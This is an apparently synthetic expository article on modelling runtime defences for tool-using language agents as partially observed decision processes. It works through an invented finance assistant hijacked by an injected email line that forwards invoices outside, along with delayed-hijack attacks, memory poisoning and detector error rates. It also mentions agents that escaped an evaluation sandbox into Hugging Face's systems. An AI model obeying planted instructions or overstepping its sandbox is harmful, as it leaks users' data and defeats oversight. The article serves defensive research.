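# Partially observed decision models for defending tool-using language agents at run time

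## What a runtime defence must decide, and what a POMDP is

A tool-using agent is a language model that works in a loop, reading inputs, calling external tools, and reading what the tools return. Companies give such agents access to mail, files and payment systems, and much of what the agents read there comes from strangers. An attacker can put instructions in an email or a web page for an agent to read and follow. Runtime defence means detecting this while the agent is working and limiting the damage. The defender cannot directly see whether an attacker's text is steering the agent, and must rely on detectors that miss some attacks and raise false alarms. At every step, the defender must decide whether to let the agent continue, take away some of its tools, ask a person, or stop it. A partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model for sequences of decisions like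 these, where the true state is hidden and the decision maker has to infer it from noisy observations.

### The agent loop and a planted instruction

*AGENTARMOR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) breaks the loop into five steps. First, the developer's standing instructions and the user's request enter the model's context, the text it works from. The model may then write out a thought about what to do next. It emits a tool call with parameters, such as a command to read a file. The tool runs and returns its output. That output joins the context, and the model goes back to thinking.

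Suppose the finance office of a small company has an assistant that can read mail, search files, send messages and make payments. (The example is invented, and any numbers attached to it are illustrative.) An employee asks the assistant to go through the inbox and deal with the supplier bills. The third email looks like a routine note from a supplier, but a line near the bottom contains a request to collect the company's recent invoices and forward them to an outside address "for reconciliation". The employee never asked for that, yet the line enters the assistant's context as text alongside the employee's own request. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) describes agents of this sort as mixing instructions and data in one channel. Nothing in that channel reliably distinguishes an order from text that is only meant to be read.

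This is an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content the agent reads to redirect its actions. In a direct injection, the hostile instruction is in the user's prompt. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) assumes an attacker who can put text into places such as email bodies but cannot alter the agent's instructions or code. *AgentDrift* (2026), a benchmark of hijacked agent runs, similarly assumes an attacker who controls the content of something the agent reads but not the user's request, the model's weights or the tools. Such an attacker can still do harm. Wang and colleagues cite EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which instructions injected through emails caused data to be sent to the attackers' servers without the victim clicking anything.

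### Why a single step rarely settles the matter

Suppose the assistant does fall for the mail. It searches the files for invoices, which the employee's own task also requires, and opens a few. Then it sends a message with attachments to someone outside the company, as finance assistants often do for accountants and auditors. Each step has an innocent explanation, but the run as a whole looks much more suspicious than any single step.

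The incoming text is ambiguous too. *RAISED* (2026) notes that tool results can contain legitimate instructions, such as a request to confirm something with a code sent to the inbox, so an agent that ignored them all would fail at some ordinary tasks. *AttriGuard* (2026) gives a harder case, in which a user tells the agent to complete the to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit. The attacker only has to add an item, and an agent that carries it out is doing what the user said. A detector for instruction-like text will flag many harmless emails. Even when it flags a real injection, the agent may have ignored the planted text.

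An injection may also take effect only after several steps. *CoDeL* (2026) measures this delay as an "attack latency interval", which runs from the round in which the injected text becomes readable to the round in which the agent first departs from the user's task. *DriftNet* (2026), a detector that labels every step of a run, has a separate pattern for delayed hijacks, in which ordinary steps come between the injection and the first hostile action. The finance assistant might read the planted mail at step 3, pay two genuine bills, and forward the invoices at step 7. A defence that judges step 7 by itself has little evidence beyond an outgoing message to an unfamiliar address. The detector's mild alarm at step 3 should affect how the defence treats that message, but a defence without memory has discarded it. The alarm and the message may be quite strong evidence together, even if each is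 too weak to justify blocking anything.

This argument has limits. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) studies runs in which no single step triggers a guardrail and the deviation is visible only over the whole trajectory, but also notes that an attacker who can override the system's guardrails needs only one step. Against that attacker, filtering inputs and outputs directly matters more than any record of past suspicion. Memory therefore supplements a good single-step filter but does not replace it.

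A defence with memory must still decide how to respond. The detector in *AgentWatcher* (2026) examines everything the agent has retrieved so far and gives a yes or no; on a yes, it can halt the agent and warn the user. Halting is sensible when an attack is nearly certain but too disruptive when the evidence is weak. An employee whose assistant halts at every oddly worded supplier email will soon want the defence switched off. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) observes that false alarms also degrade the agent's usefulness in a way that operators notice less readily than attacks that get through. The defence therefore needs a range of responses and a way to choose among them based on the strength of the accumulated evidence.

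### The model

*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduces the POMDP with the example of a robot lost in an office building. Its movements sometimes fail, and a corridor can look like a corner. If it chose each move from the latest camera reading alone, it would do the same thing in every place that looks the same, which is unlikely to work well. The robot has to remember what it did and saw, and use a map to work out where it probably is.

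Written with costs in place of rewards, a POMDP consists of

$$(S,\ A,\ \Omega,\ T,\ O,\ C,\ \gamma).$$

$S$ is the set of possible states, $A$ the set of actions available to the decision maker, and $\Omega$ the set of observations. The transition model $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that the state moves from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$. The observation model $O(o \mid s', a)$ gives the probability of receiving observation $o$ after action $a$ leads to state $s'$. $C(s,a)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, determines the weight given to later costs. "Markov" refers to the assumption in $T$ that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

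Two further objects do the work at run time. The belief is a probability distribution over the states given everything so far,

$$b_t(s) = P(s_t = s \mid a_0, o_1, a_1, o_2, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

and the policy $\pi$ is a rule that maps each belief to an action. The aim is to find the policy with the lowest expected discounted cost,

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, C(s_t, a_t)\right], \qquad a_t = \pi(b_t).$$

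In the finance example the decision maker is the controller: the defender's software outside the agent, which watches each step and chooses a mitigation.

| Element | Symbol | In the finance assistant |
|---|---|---|
| States | $S$ | Whether the assistant is acting for the employee or on the planted mail; at its simplest, clean or compromised |
| Actions | $A$ | Mitigations: let the step run, withdraw the message tool, hold a payment for a person's approval, end the session |
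| Observations | $\Omega$ | Detector results, such as "instruction-like text in a mail" or "message to a new recipient" |
| Transition model | $T(s' \mid s,a)$ | The chance that a clean assistant becomes compromised at the next step, under the mitigation in force |
| Observation model | $O(o \mid s',a)$ | How often each detector result occurs with a clean assistant, and how often with a compromised one |
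| Cost | $C(s,a)$ | Leaked invoices and fraudulent payments, but also delayed work and reviewers' time |
| Discount | $\gamma$ | The weight on later steps of the session |
| Belief | $b(s)$ | The current probability that the planted mail is steering the assistant |
| Policy | $\pi(b)$ | A rule such as "above a certain probability of compromise, hold all payments" |

Kaelbling and colleagues note that the discounted sum equals the expected total in a process that ends at each step with probability $1-\gamma$. A discount of $\gamma = 0.95$ therefore suits sessions that last 20 steps on average.

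An example from the same paper, a robot in a four-cell corridor, shows how a belief changes. The cells run from west to east, and the third is the goal. The robot recognises the goal when it stands there, but the other three cells look identical. It starts out giving each of those three a probability of one third. A step east succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise goes west, and if a wall is in the way, the robot stays put. After one step east without seeing the goal, the probabilities are 0.10 for the first cell, 0.45 for the second and 0.45 for the fourth. After another such step they are 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. The robot now has a fair idea of where it is, even though it received the same uninformative reading both times, because that reading implies something different after each move. The controller updates its belief in the same way, using Bayes' rule to combine the old belief, the last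 mitigation and the new detector result.

The controller keeps a whole distribution because the most probable state, though simpler, doesn't show how sure the controller is. "Clean" is the more likely state whether the chance of compromise is 1% or 30%, but a large payment should probably go through at 1% and wait for a person at 30%.

Kaelbling and colleagues also show that a correctly computed belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning that the full session log gives the controller no further information about the present state. This result assumes that $T$ and $O$ are right, but a defender's $T$ and $O$ are estimates of how often attacks happen and how detectors behave on attacks that nobody has yet seen.

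Most actions both change the situation and gather information, so a POMDP does not separate the two kinds. Holding a payment for approval protects the money, and the reviewer's answer is also evidence about the agent. Withdrawing the message tool limits the harm, but it may also prevent the defence from seeing behaviour that would reveal a compromised agent.

### Whose decision problem it is

Papers on language agents use the term POMDP in two easily confused ways. Often the decision maker is the agent. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which is about whether agents know when not to act, describes an agent that holds a belief about its own task, revises it as tool results arrive, and should decline to act when acting would do harm. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026), a survey of agent security, uses an adversarial POMDP to describe how an agent's belief diverges when nobody validates what it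 observes. In *CoER* (2026), the agent is also the defender, and it plays a partially observable game against an attacker who writes text into its tool results.

In the runtime defence considered here, the controller is the decision maker, and its environment includes the agent, the user, the tools and the attacker. "Action", "observation" and "belief" therefore refer to different things for the controller than for the agent. A tool call is one of the agent's actions, but for the controller it is input for the detectors to score. When an email arrives, the agent observes its body and the controller observes the detectors' output on it. The beliefs differ most, because an injection works by changing what the agent takes its task to be, and the controller's belief is an estimate of whether that has happened.

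A model that treats the attacker as part of the environment describes the attacker's behaviour with fixed probabilities, but a person who studies the defence and changes tactics does not behave that way. *CoER* therefore gives the attacker moves of its own. A model with a single decision-maker is easier to fit and solve, but a designer who chooses it needs to test the resulting defence against attackers who adapt.

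### What the controller can intercept, and why it runs outside the agent

The controller can intervene at four points in the loop. First, it can check inputs before the model reads them. Second, it can intercept a tool result before it joins the context. *Beyond Pattern Matching* describes a gate that runs several kinds of detector over the raw result, then blocks, flags or sanitises it. Third, it can hold a tool call before the tool runs. Wang and colleagues note that the defender can then examine the chosen tool and its parameters, as well as the model's written thoughts if the provider does not hide them. Fourth, it can intervene when the agent writes to memory, since many agents keep notes between sessions. If an injection makes the assistant record that supplier invoices always go to the outside address, that note can affect later sessions. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) treats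 memory contamination as a separate threat from direct and indirect injection.

The controller usually has no access to the model's internals. *AttriGuard*, for example, assumes a defender who runs the agent's pipeline like a system administrator and can intercept its actions and observations, but who generally treats the model as a black box.

A defence could also be a paragraph in the system prompt that warns the model about suspicious mail. That paragraph would sit in the same context as the attacker's text, and the model, which is the component under suspicion, would decide which of the two to follow. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* objects that the security argument for making the model better at ignoring injected text is only probabilistic and assumes an attacker who does not adapt. Its alternative is a small deterministic mechanism that must authorise every action the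 model proposes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formalises such a monitor as an initial state, a function that allows or denies each request and each read of untrusted content, and a function that updates the monitor's state. In one version, the state is the set of tools the agent may still use. A POMDP controller has the same structure if the belief becomes part of the state and the controller has more options than allow and deny.

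A fixed rule can forbid payments to accounts outside an approved list whatever the detectors report, and no wording in an email can change it. A fixed rule works less well for forwarding an invoice to an outside address, because that is sometimes the right thing to do. In such cases it helps to have a belief, meaning an estimated probability of compromise. The controller runs outside the agent's context, but an attacker may still reach it through its detectors, which have to read the attacker's text. A detector built on a language model may itself be open to injection.

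### Where the framing comes from

The mathematics of POMDPs is half a century older than tool-using language agents. Karl Johan Åström described control with incomplete information about the state in 1965, operations researchers developed the theory, and Kaelbling and colleagues connected it to planning in artificial intelligence in a 1998 paper.

Computer security researchers have applied POMDPs to network intrusions, where a defender likewise sees alerts but never the attacker's actual progress. In *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, a doctoral thesis built on papers from 2022 to 2024, Hammar (2024) objects that experts have to configure rule-based response systems by hand, which is slow and error-prone. He instead treats the response as an optimal control problem, beginning with the question of when to intervene. He tests the resulting strategies on an emulated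 network because earlier systems with optimality guarantees had been evaluated only by analysis or simulation.

Several papers from 2026 continue this line. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, the defender of an industrial control network keeps a belief about the attacker's progress and minimises expected cumulative cost. *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* uses hidden states that run from normal through suspicious to compromised, and a typical action is to require stronger authentication at a vendor's gateway. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* uses policies that react only to the current observation, which includes a fading record of past alerts as a simpler substitute for a proper belief.

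The idea is very recent for language agents. The closest match is *Adversarial Intent is a Latent Variable* (Singh, Pahuja and colleagues, 2026), in which a separate trust agent approves, mitigates or refuses at each checkpoint, though its belief is a summary that a language model writes. Other work implements parts of the idea. The monitor in *RATION* (2026) adds up risk as the agent works, for instance by counting write and execute calls, and intervenes past a threshold. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026) keeps a trust score and, when it drops too low, shrinks the agent's permissions or sends the subtask to a verifier. A count or a heuristic score is not a probability, so a designer cannot multiply it by the harm from a stolen invoice and compare the result with the harm from a false alarm. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) does keep Bayesian beliefs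 and tie interventions to them, but those beliefs concern slow-moving risk in a system's datasets, hardware and models, not whether an email took over the agent a few steps ago.

*CSLE* (2026), which describes the platform behind Hammar's network defence experiments, estimates from 21,000 samples how many alerts and login attempts a defender should expect in each 30-second interval. Research on language agents still lags in this respect, as no published work appears to have made similar estimates for injection detectors and then used the fitted probabilities to choose among graded mitigations.

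## Defining the hidden state and how it changes

The designer has to decide what the controller is uncertain about before anyone can estimate such probabilities. "Compromised" has at least three meanings in work on agents, and the same run of the finance assistant counts as compromised under some of them but not others.

### What counts as compromise

Under the loosest definition, an agent is compromised as soon as hostile text reaches it. *AgentWatcher* uses this definition for its detection problem. The finance assistant would be compromised from step 3, when it opens the planted mail, even if it then ignored the planted line and paid the bills correctly.

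Under a stricter definition, the agent is compromised only once it acts on the planted text. *ARGUS* (2026), a defence that audits an agent before each state-changing action, aims to block an action if planted text has changed it from what the agent would otherwise have done. *AgentSys* (2026) likewise defines an injection by the divergence it causes in the agent's actions or observations. The finance assistant would then be compromised only from step 7, when it forwards the invoices. The state is hidden partly because nobody has an undisturbed run to compare with at run time.

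The widest meaning of compromise covers any action outside the user's authority. An agent can exceed its authority with no outside attacker. In July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, agents under evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems as a by-product of trying to solve their assigned tasks. Those agents were compromised under the widest meaning, but not if compromise means following an attacker's instructions. The wide definition covers more harm, but it makes the hazard rate hard to interpret because part of the risk would no longer depend on what the agent reads. A detector for planted text would be useless against that part.

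The model here therefore covers only compromise by an attacker's instructions. An agent is compromised once it has adopted such an instruction, even if it has not yet carried it out. *PropGuard* (2026), which diagnoses agents that work in groups, uses a similar definition. It counts an agent as compromised if it blindly follows corrupted tool output, but not if its memory is clean and its answer reflects independent reasoning. For agents that overstep without an attacker's influence, the designer can use fixed permission rules or add a separate hidden state with its own hazard rate.

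A designer who wants guarantees might prefer a more pessimistic assumption. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* assumes that the model may obey any content it has read, and may use everything in its memory, including secrets, to do so. Reading untrusted text is then equivalent to obeying it, and the state is no longer hidden because the controller can log what the agent reads. This assumption is useful for proofs, but the finance assistant reads strangers' mail all day, so it would spend nearly every session in the worst state.

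### Two states or four

The smallest useful model has two states, clean and compromised. A four-state model adds one state for an agent that has read hostile text but has not been compromised by it, and another for an attack that has spread into notes or files.

| State | In the finance assistant | Mitigation that fits it |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | No planted text in the context | Let the step run |
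| Exposed | The planted line is in the context, but the assistant is still doing the employee's task | Strip the mail from the context, or withdraw the message tool while it remains there |
| Compromised | The assistant has taken up the planted instruction | Hold payments and messages for a person, or end the session |
| Contaminated | The instruction also sits in notes or files that later sessions load | Restore the notes from an earlier copy, since a new session would load them again |

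The clean, exposed and compromised states roughly match the three kinds of run in *CoDeL*: no injection, an injection that the agent resists, and an injection that succeeds. But those labels describe whole runs after the event, whereas a state can change at any step. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* investigates whether exposure leaves a trace in the model's internal activations regardless of whether the model goes on to comply. It uses probes, which are small classifiers trained to read those activations. A controller without access to the activations has to infer exposure from the text and the agent's behaviour.

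Contamination matters because it persists after the session ends. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews one study in which planted content entered memory in up to 99.8% of attempts on one model. When the agent later retrieved the content, it took the attacker's intended action in 60–89% of the evaluations. The overall success rate of the attack depended strongly on the model and its memory-management software. The review also reports that ordinary defences against prompt injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

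Notes can also become corrupted without an attacker. *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic* (2026) studies how ordinary conversations gradually corrupt the files that set an agent's default behaviour. A controller whose only response is to restore the notes can use one state for both malicious and accidental corruption, because the remedy is the same.

A state is worth including in the model only if it can change the controller's decisions. For example, a designer could split "compromised" into two states, one for an assistant seeking money and one for an assistant seeking documents. This split is useful only if the controller would act differently in each state, such as by holding payments in one and messages in the other. Similarly, the model doesn't need the "contaminated" state if the assistant keeps nothing between sessions.

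### Facts the controller can already see

The controller can observe much of what bears on the decision. It sets the assistant's permissions and can read a pending tool call before the tool runs. Singh and colleagues accordingly divide the state in their model into an observable environment (documents and tool outputs) and a hidden part that is either benign or malicious.

Suppose the finance assistant has four permission levels: all tools, payments only with approval, no payments or outgoing messages, and read-only. Pending calls have three sensitivity levels: low for a file search, medium for a message to a colleague, and high for a payment or a message to an outsider. With four hidden states, this makes $4 \times 4 \times 3 = 48$ combined states. The controller can always observe which of the twelve combinations of permission and sensitivity applies, so a belief over all 48 states would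 assign zero probability to 44 of them. The controller therefore keeps a belief over only the four hidden states and looks up the permission and sensitivity levels.

If $x_t$ stands for the visible facts, the policy becomes

$$a_t = \pi(b_t, x_t).$$

The same 30% chance of compromise can then let a file search through and hold a payment.

Visible facts still affect the belief about the hidden state. The transition probabilities depend on the permission level, because an assistant with no permission to write notes can hardly contaminate them. The pending call is also evidence, because the assistant chose it, and a compromised assistant probably attempts outside messages and payments more often than a clean one. The observation model has to count that evidence even though the call's sensitivity is known.

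### The transition matrix

Take the two-state model, and suppose the controller lets every step run. The example assumes a hazard rate of 0.01 per step, and it assumes that compromise persists unless the controller treats it. With rows for the present state and columns for the next one, both in the order clean, compromised, the transition matrix is

$$T_{\text{allow}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.99 & 0.01 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

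The zero means that a compromised assistant never recovers by itself. This is a little pessimistic, but injected instructions tend to stay in the agent's working context from one step to the next, as *AgentSys* assumes in its threat model. Each mitigation has its own matrix. The matrix for restarting the assistant with an empty context, for example, would have a positive number in place of the zero.

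An assistant that starts clean is still clean after $n$ steps with probability $0.99^n$. Over 50 steps, the chance of compromise is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 1 - 0.605 = 0.395,$$

or about 39.5%. Over 20 steps it is about 18%. These figures describe what the controller should believe if it had no detectors at all. They are also very sensitive to the hazard rate: at 0.001 per step, the chance over 50 steps falls to 4.9%.

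The calculation treats the steps as independent, but they aren't quite. An assistant that has ignored one planted email will probably ignore a second with the same wording. For a given average hazard, this kind of dependence makes the probability of at least one compromise lower than the formula gives.

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) uses the same formula for contamination. If $p_w$ is the chance that an interaction with outside content leaves something hostile in a persistent store that the agent can later retrieve from, the probability of at least one such write after $N$ interactions is $1-(1-p_w)^N$. The paper presents this as a stylised model with independent trials and no detection or deletion, and warns against using it as a general estimate of risk. The model still shows how memory lets risk accumulate across sessions, because starting a new session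 clears the assistant's context but does not reset $N$. With $p_w = 0.001$, fifty sessions of 20 interactions each give a 63% chance of a poisoned store if nobody ever cleans it.

### Delayed attacks and the Markov condition

The transition matrix relies on the Markov condition, which means that the next state depends only on the current state and the mitigation. The two-state model can easily violate this condition because its "clean" state includes both an assistant that has read nothing hostile and one that has a planted instruction in its context and may still follow it.

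*CoDeL*'s measure of delay bears directly on this problem. For a successful attack, the delay is

$$\Lambda = t_{\text{dev}} - t_{\text{inj}},$$

the round of the first deviation minus the round of the injection. The researchers plant the text themselves, so they know $t_{\text{inj}}$ exactly. They have to attribute $t_{\text{dev}}$. A language model compares the attacked run with a clean run of the same task and picks the first action that only the injection can explain. To compare runs of different lengths, the researchers divide the delay by the length of the longer run and cap the result at 1. If the finance assistant reads the planted mail at step 3 and forwards the invoices at step 7 of a ten-step run, and the clean run is no longer than that, the delay is 4 and the normalised delay 0.4.

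Delaying the harmful step also makes attacks more likely to succeed. The researchers rewrote 48 attacks from AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, so that the agent would take several reasonable steps before the harmful one. They left the goal, the position of the planted text and the target tool unchanged. The success rate against PIGuard, a filter for incoming text, rose from 14.6% to 33.3%. In LatentDojo, a separate set of 132 attack scenarios, the success rate rose from 26.3% to 42.1% as the delay grew.

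A four-state model can represent delay. Let $e$ be the chance that hostile text enters the context in a step, and $q$ the chance that the agent takes it up at once. An exposed agent takes it up later with probability $d$ per step, and an exposed or compromised agent copies it into notes with probability $w$. In the order clean, exposed, compromised, contaminated:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 1-e & e(1-q) & eq & 0 \\ 0 & 1-d-w & d & w \\ 0 & 0 & 1-w & w \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

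With the invented values $e = 0.04$ and $q = 0.25$, a clean assistant becomes compromised at once with probability $eq = 0.01$, the hazard rate used above. Let $d = 0.05$ and, for simplicity, $w = 0$. An uncompromised assistant's chance of becoming compromised is then 1% at the first step and about 2.4% at the 21st, because by then more than a third of uncompromised assistants have planted text in their context. This rise is absent from a two-state model with a fixed hazard of 0.01. The exposed state can therefore be worth keeping even if it needs no mitigation of its own, because it improves the forecasts used for later decisions.

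The exposed state also has a limitation. If $d$ is constant, an agent exposed for ten steps is as likely to turn at the next step as one exposed a moment ago. An attacker can break that assumption by telling the agent to finish a genuine payment first. To account for this, the designer can let $d$ depend on a visible fact, such as whether a payment has gone through since the last outside mail arrived.

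The delays reported in *CoDeL* don't directly give a value for $d$, because they cover only successful attacks and the LatentDojo scenarios came from an automated search that favoured long delays. The delays also combine the time an agent spends exposed with the time it spends compromised but still behaving normally. The experiments used only models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and *CoDeL* leaves open whether larger models would notice a delayed attack sooner or find its framing more persuasive.

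### Longer lists of states

Some security researchers divide attacks much more finely. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, treat prompt injection as the start of a malware-like attack with seven stages:

1. Initial access, in which the attacker's text enters the model's context
2. Privilege escalation, in which it overcomes the model's refusals
3. Reconnaissance, which comes after entry here and not before it as in conventional intrusions
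4. Persistence, through poisoned memory or retrieval
5. Command and control
6. Lateral movement to other systems and users
7. Actions on the objective, such as data theft or unauthorised transactions

The paper examines 36 studies and incidents. Its abstract counts at least 21 attacks that pass through four or more stages, while its introduction gives 15. Either figure supports the idea that an attack takes time and leaves a controller several chances to intervene.

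The finance assistant may not need a hidden state for each of the seven stages. Initial access corresponds to exposure and persistence to contamination, and the controller would hold the same calls in most of the others. Lateral movement might need its own state in a company where assistants write to each other, because the right response would then include the other assistants. Brodt and colleagues also note that attackers may skip or merge stages, or carry them out at the same time. A designer who borrows the list should therefore allow jumps between stages that aren't adjacent. If the transition matrix gives a jump zero probability, the model rules it out however strong the evidence.

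*Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks*, an October 2026 proposal for industrial plants, defines a hidden state with many more parts. It includes the asset's condition, which may be normal, exposed, suspicious, compromised or recovering. It also includes the attacker's stage, the level of AI capability, the production mode, the defensive posture, the asset's criticality and the potential physical impact.

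The paper doesn't give the number of states or parameters, but the number of parameters grows quickly with the number of states. With $n$ states, a general transition matrix has $n(n-1)$ free probabilities for each mitigation, because each row must sum to one. Two states need 2 and four states need at most 12. If each of the six other components had three levels, a single industrial asset would have $5 \times 3^6 = 3{,}645$ states and about 13.3 million transition probabilities for each mitigation, and the plant in the paper's case study has 74 assets.

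The operators already know some of these components, such as the production mode, the defensive posture and the asset's criticality. Moving those three out of the hidden state leaves, by the same arithmetic, 135 states and about 18,000 probabilities, which is still far too many to estimate from the few attacks any one plant experiences. The paper recommends a factored belief, which keeps a separate probability of compromise for each zone of the plant. This requires far fewer parameters, but treating the zones as independent would ignore that a break-in in one zone makes neighboring zones less safe.

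In 1,000 simulated attack episodes, the proposed defence let 3.3% of attacks reach the physical process, compared with 7.1% under threshold rules and 24.7% under a static baseline. The comparison covers the whole system, so it does not measure how much the long state list contributed.

Singh and colleagues include document meanings, tool settings, reasoning traces and attack strategies in the state. This makes exact updating intractable, so they represent the belief as a written summary. A short list of states loses most of that detail, but it allows exact updating and requires few enough probabilities for a designer to estimate and check.

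### Estimating the hazard rate

The hazard varies with what the assistant reads. Suppose 10 steps in a 50-step session open outside mail, each with a hazard of 0.05, and the other 40 carry no risk. The average hazard is 0.01 per step, and the chance of compromise over the session is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40.1%, almost the same as with a constant hazard of 0.01. But if the model assumed a constant hazard, the belief that the assistant is compromised would rise during the 40 safe steps and rise too little after each of the 10 risky ones.

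The hazard also varies with the source of the text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) examines 9,676 pages containing injections, drawn from Common Crawl, a public web archive. Injection rates were lower among the 10,000 most popular domains and rose sharply beyond rank 100,000. Some topics, including job listings and shopping, had elevated rates even on certain popular sites. A controller can look up a site's rank and topic, so the hazard can depend on them.

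The simplest estimate is a product:

$$h = P(\text{hostile text enters}) \times P(\text{agent takes it up} \mid \text{hostile text enters}).$$

For the first factor, the designer can have people label a sample of the mail and pages the assistant reads. Raw detector counts are too unreliable to use instead. When Google scanned Common Crawl for injections, false positives overwhelmed the results, and many of the hits were research papers and articles about prompt injection. A finance office that subscribes to a security newsletter would have the same problem on a smaller scale.

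The designer can estimate the second factor by replaying known injections against the assistant in a test environment. As a rough guide, attacks in *CoDeL*'s tests succeeded in 18.9% to 37.7% of cases across three benchmarks and two undefended models. These rates cover whole runs, so they combine immediate and delayed uptake. The figure also depends on the assistant's architecture. In the dual-LLM pattern described in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, the planning model never sees untrusted text, and an injection can only corrupt the answers that a quarantined second model returns.

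Multiplying a benchmark's success rate by the frequency of injections on the web would be a mistake, because the two describe different attacks. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes Google's finding that most of the injections looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners, without the advanced techniques found in recent research. With an uptake rate of 25%, the example's hazard of 0.01 implies hostile text in 4% of steps. That is probably far more than an ordinary inbox contains, though an office that someone is deliberately targeting could receive more.

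The rate also changes over time. Slashdot quotes a 32% relative rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026, so a hazard estimate from last year may be too low, even for an assistant that still reads the same kinds of pages.

Once the assistant is in use, the designer can correct the first guess using the assistant's records. One simple method treats the guess of 0.01 as one compromise in 100 earlier steps. If investigators then confirm two compromises in 1,000 clean-start steps, the new estimate is $(1+2)/(100+1{,}000)$, or about 0.0027. The designer chooses the 100 to reflect how much they trust the guess.

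Most records have no labels for the hidden state. In network security, *Deep Recurrent Hidden Markov Learning Framework for Multi-Stage Advanced Persistent Threat Prediction* (2026) treats attack stages as hidden states and learns the transition probabilities with the Baum–Welch algorithm, which doesn't need labels. The algorithm starts from a guess, estimates how probable each state was at each step, uses those results to re-estimate the transition probabilities, and repeats. It needs many runs that contain attacks. Because it finds the states that best explain the alerts, they may not match the designer's idea of "exposed" or "compromised".

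Ordinary logs also record every unnoticed compromise as a clean run, so estimates of the compromise rate from them tend to be too low. Estimates from replayed benchmark attacks tend to be too high, because those attacks were written to succeed.

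## Detectors as observations, and how often they err

The controller uses the transition matrix to forecast the state, then corrects the forecast with detector results. How much a result should change the controller's belief depends on the detector's false alarm rate as well as its detection rate. What a detector examines largely determines which state it gives evidence about and whether its warning comes in time.

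| What the detector examines | Hidden state it bears on | When the signal arrives | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming text | Exposed | Often several steps before any harm | One pass of a small classifier, or several seconds of model reasoning |
| The proposed tool call | Compromised | Just before the tool runs | Milliseconds for a fixed rule, a model call for a judgement |
| The whole trajectory | Exposed and compromised | After the run, unless the detector also works on unfinished logs | One pass of a small network |
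| The agent's response to a changed context | Exposed and compromised | After a tool returns, before the next call runs | Roughly twice the model calls |
| Traps that no legitimate task touches | Compromised | When the agent reaches for the trap | Milliseconds, no model calls |

None of these is specific to contamination, but a controller can run a text detector on the assistant's notes when a new session loads them.

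### Incoming text

The text detectors that need the least compute are small classifiers that label a passage as an injection or as harmless. Their error rates can vary widely with the kind of text. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) tested a ProtectAI classifier on 284 attack prompts and 177 benign ones. In English, it caught 44.6% of the attacks and flagged 2.1% of the benign prompts, so an alarm was about 21 times as likely on an attack as on a benign prompt. In Kurdish, it caught 97.6% of the attacks but also flagged 97.5% of the benign prompts, so an alarm gave almost no evidence of an attack. Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 flagged no benign prompts in any language, but it caught only about 1% of the attacks.

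*AgentWatcher* uses a slower method that takes the agent's behaviour into account. When the agent proposes an action, a language model processes the user's task, the retrieved text and the action together. The detector measures the model's attention from the action to each token (roughly, a word fragment) of the retrieved text. It selects the three ten-token stretches with the highest attention and keeps each one with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after. A second model, with 4 billion parameters, receives these passages along with the task, the proposed action and a list of rules about what counts as an injection. It generates brief reasoning and answers yes or no.

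*AgentWatcher* tested its detector on 200 cases from AgentDojo, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. The attack success rate fell from 22% to 1% or less, and the share of benign tasks completed fell from 73% to 71%. These figures don't measure the detection or false-alarm rate, because an attack may fail when the agent ignores it, and a false alarm doesn't lower the completion rate if the agent would have failed the task anyway. Each detection took 8.2 seconds on one A100 graphics processor, so *AgentWatcher* recommends running the detector only before high-risk calls.

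The monitor is instructed to report planted text even when the agent has carried out the user's task correctly. An alarm is therefore evidence that the agent was exposed to planted text, but only indirect evidence that it was compromised. The monitor also raises false alarms on ordinary requests. In a test on AgentDyn, a benchmark that includes shopping tasks, the user wanted a pencil set, and the monitor flagged an email in which a friend asked for a replacement light bulb and supplied her account details to pay for it. The email was harmless, but it contained an unrelated task, a password and a request to spend money. A finance office receives many legitimate requests with at least two of these features.

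### Checks and traps at the tool call

A proposed tool call is more direct evidence of compromise than incoming text, because it shows what the agent is about to do. But it is hard to tell whether the user wanted the call. Task Shield, for example, checks whether each proposed action serves the user's objective. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Task Shield on AgentDojo's 97 benign tasks with three agent models, and it intervened wrongly in 10.3% to 22.7% of tasks. These rates are per task, and a task usually contains several calls.

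AgentShield detects attacks by checking the agent's tool calls, without judging intentions. It adds three fake tools to the agent's list, one of them named "exfiltrate_data_to_attacker_server", and plants five fake credentials where the agent might find them. It also checks the values in each call against an allowlist of approved bank accounts, email domains and web addresses. Any call that uses a fake tool or contains a planted credential or an unlisted value raises an alarm before the tool runs. The checks add less than 50 milliseconds per tool call and need no extra model calls.

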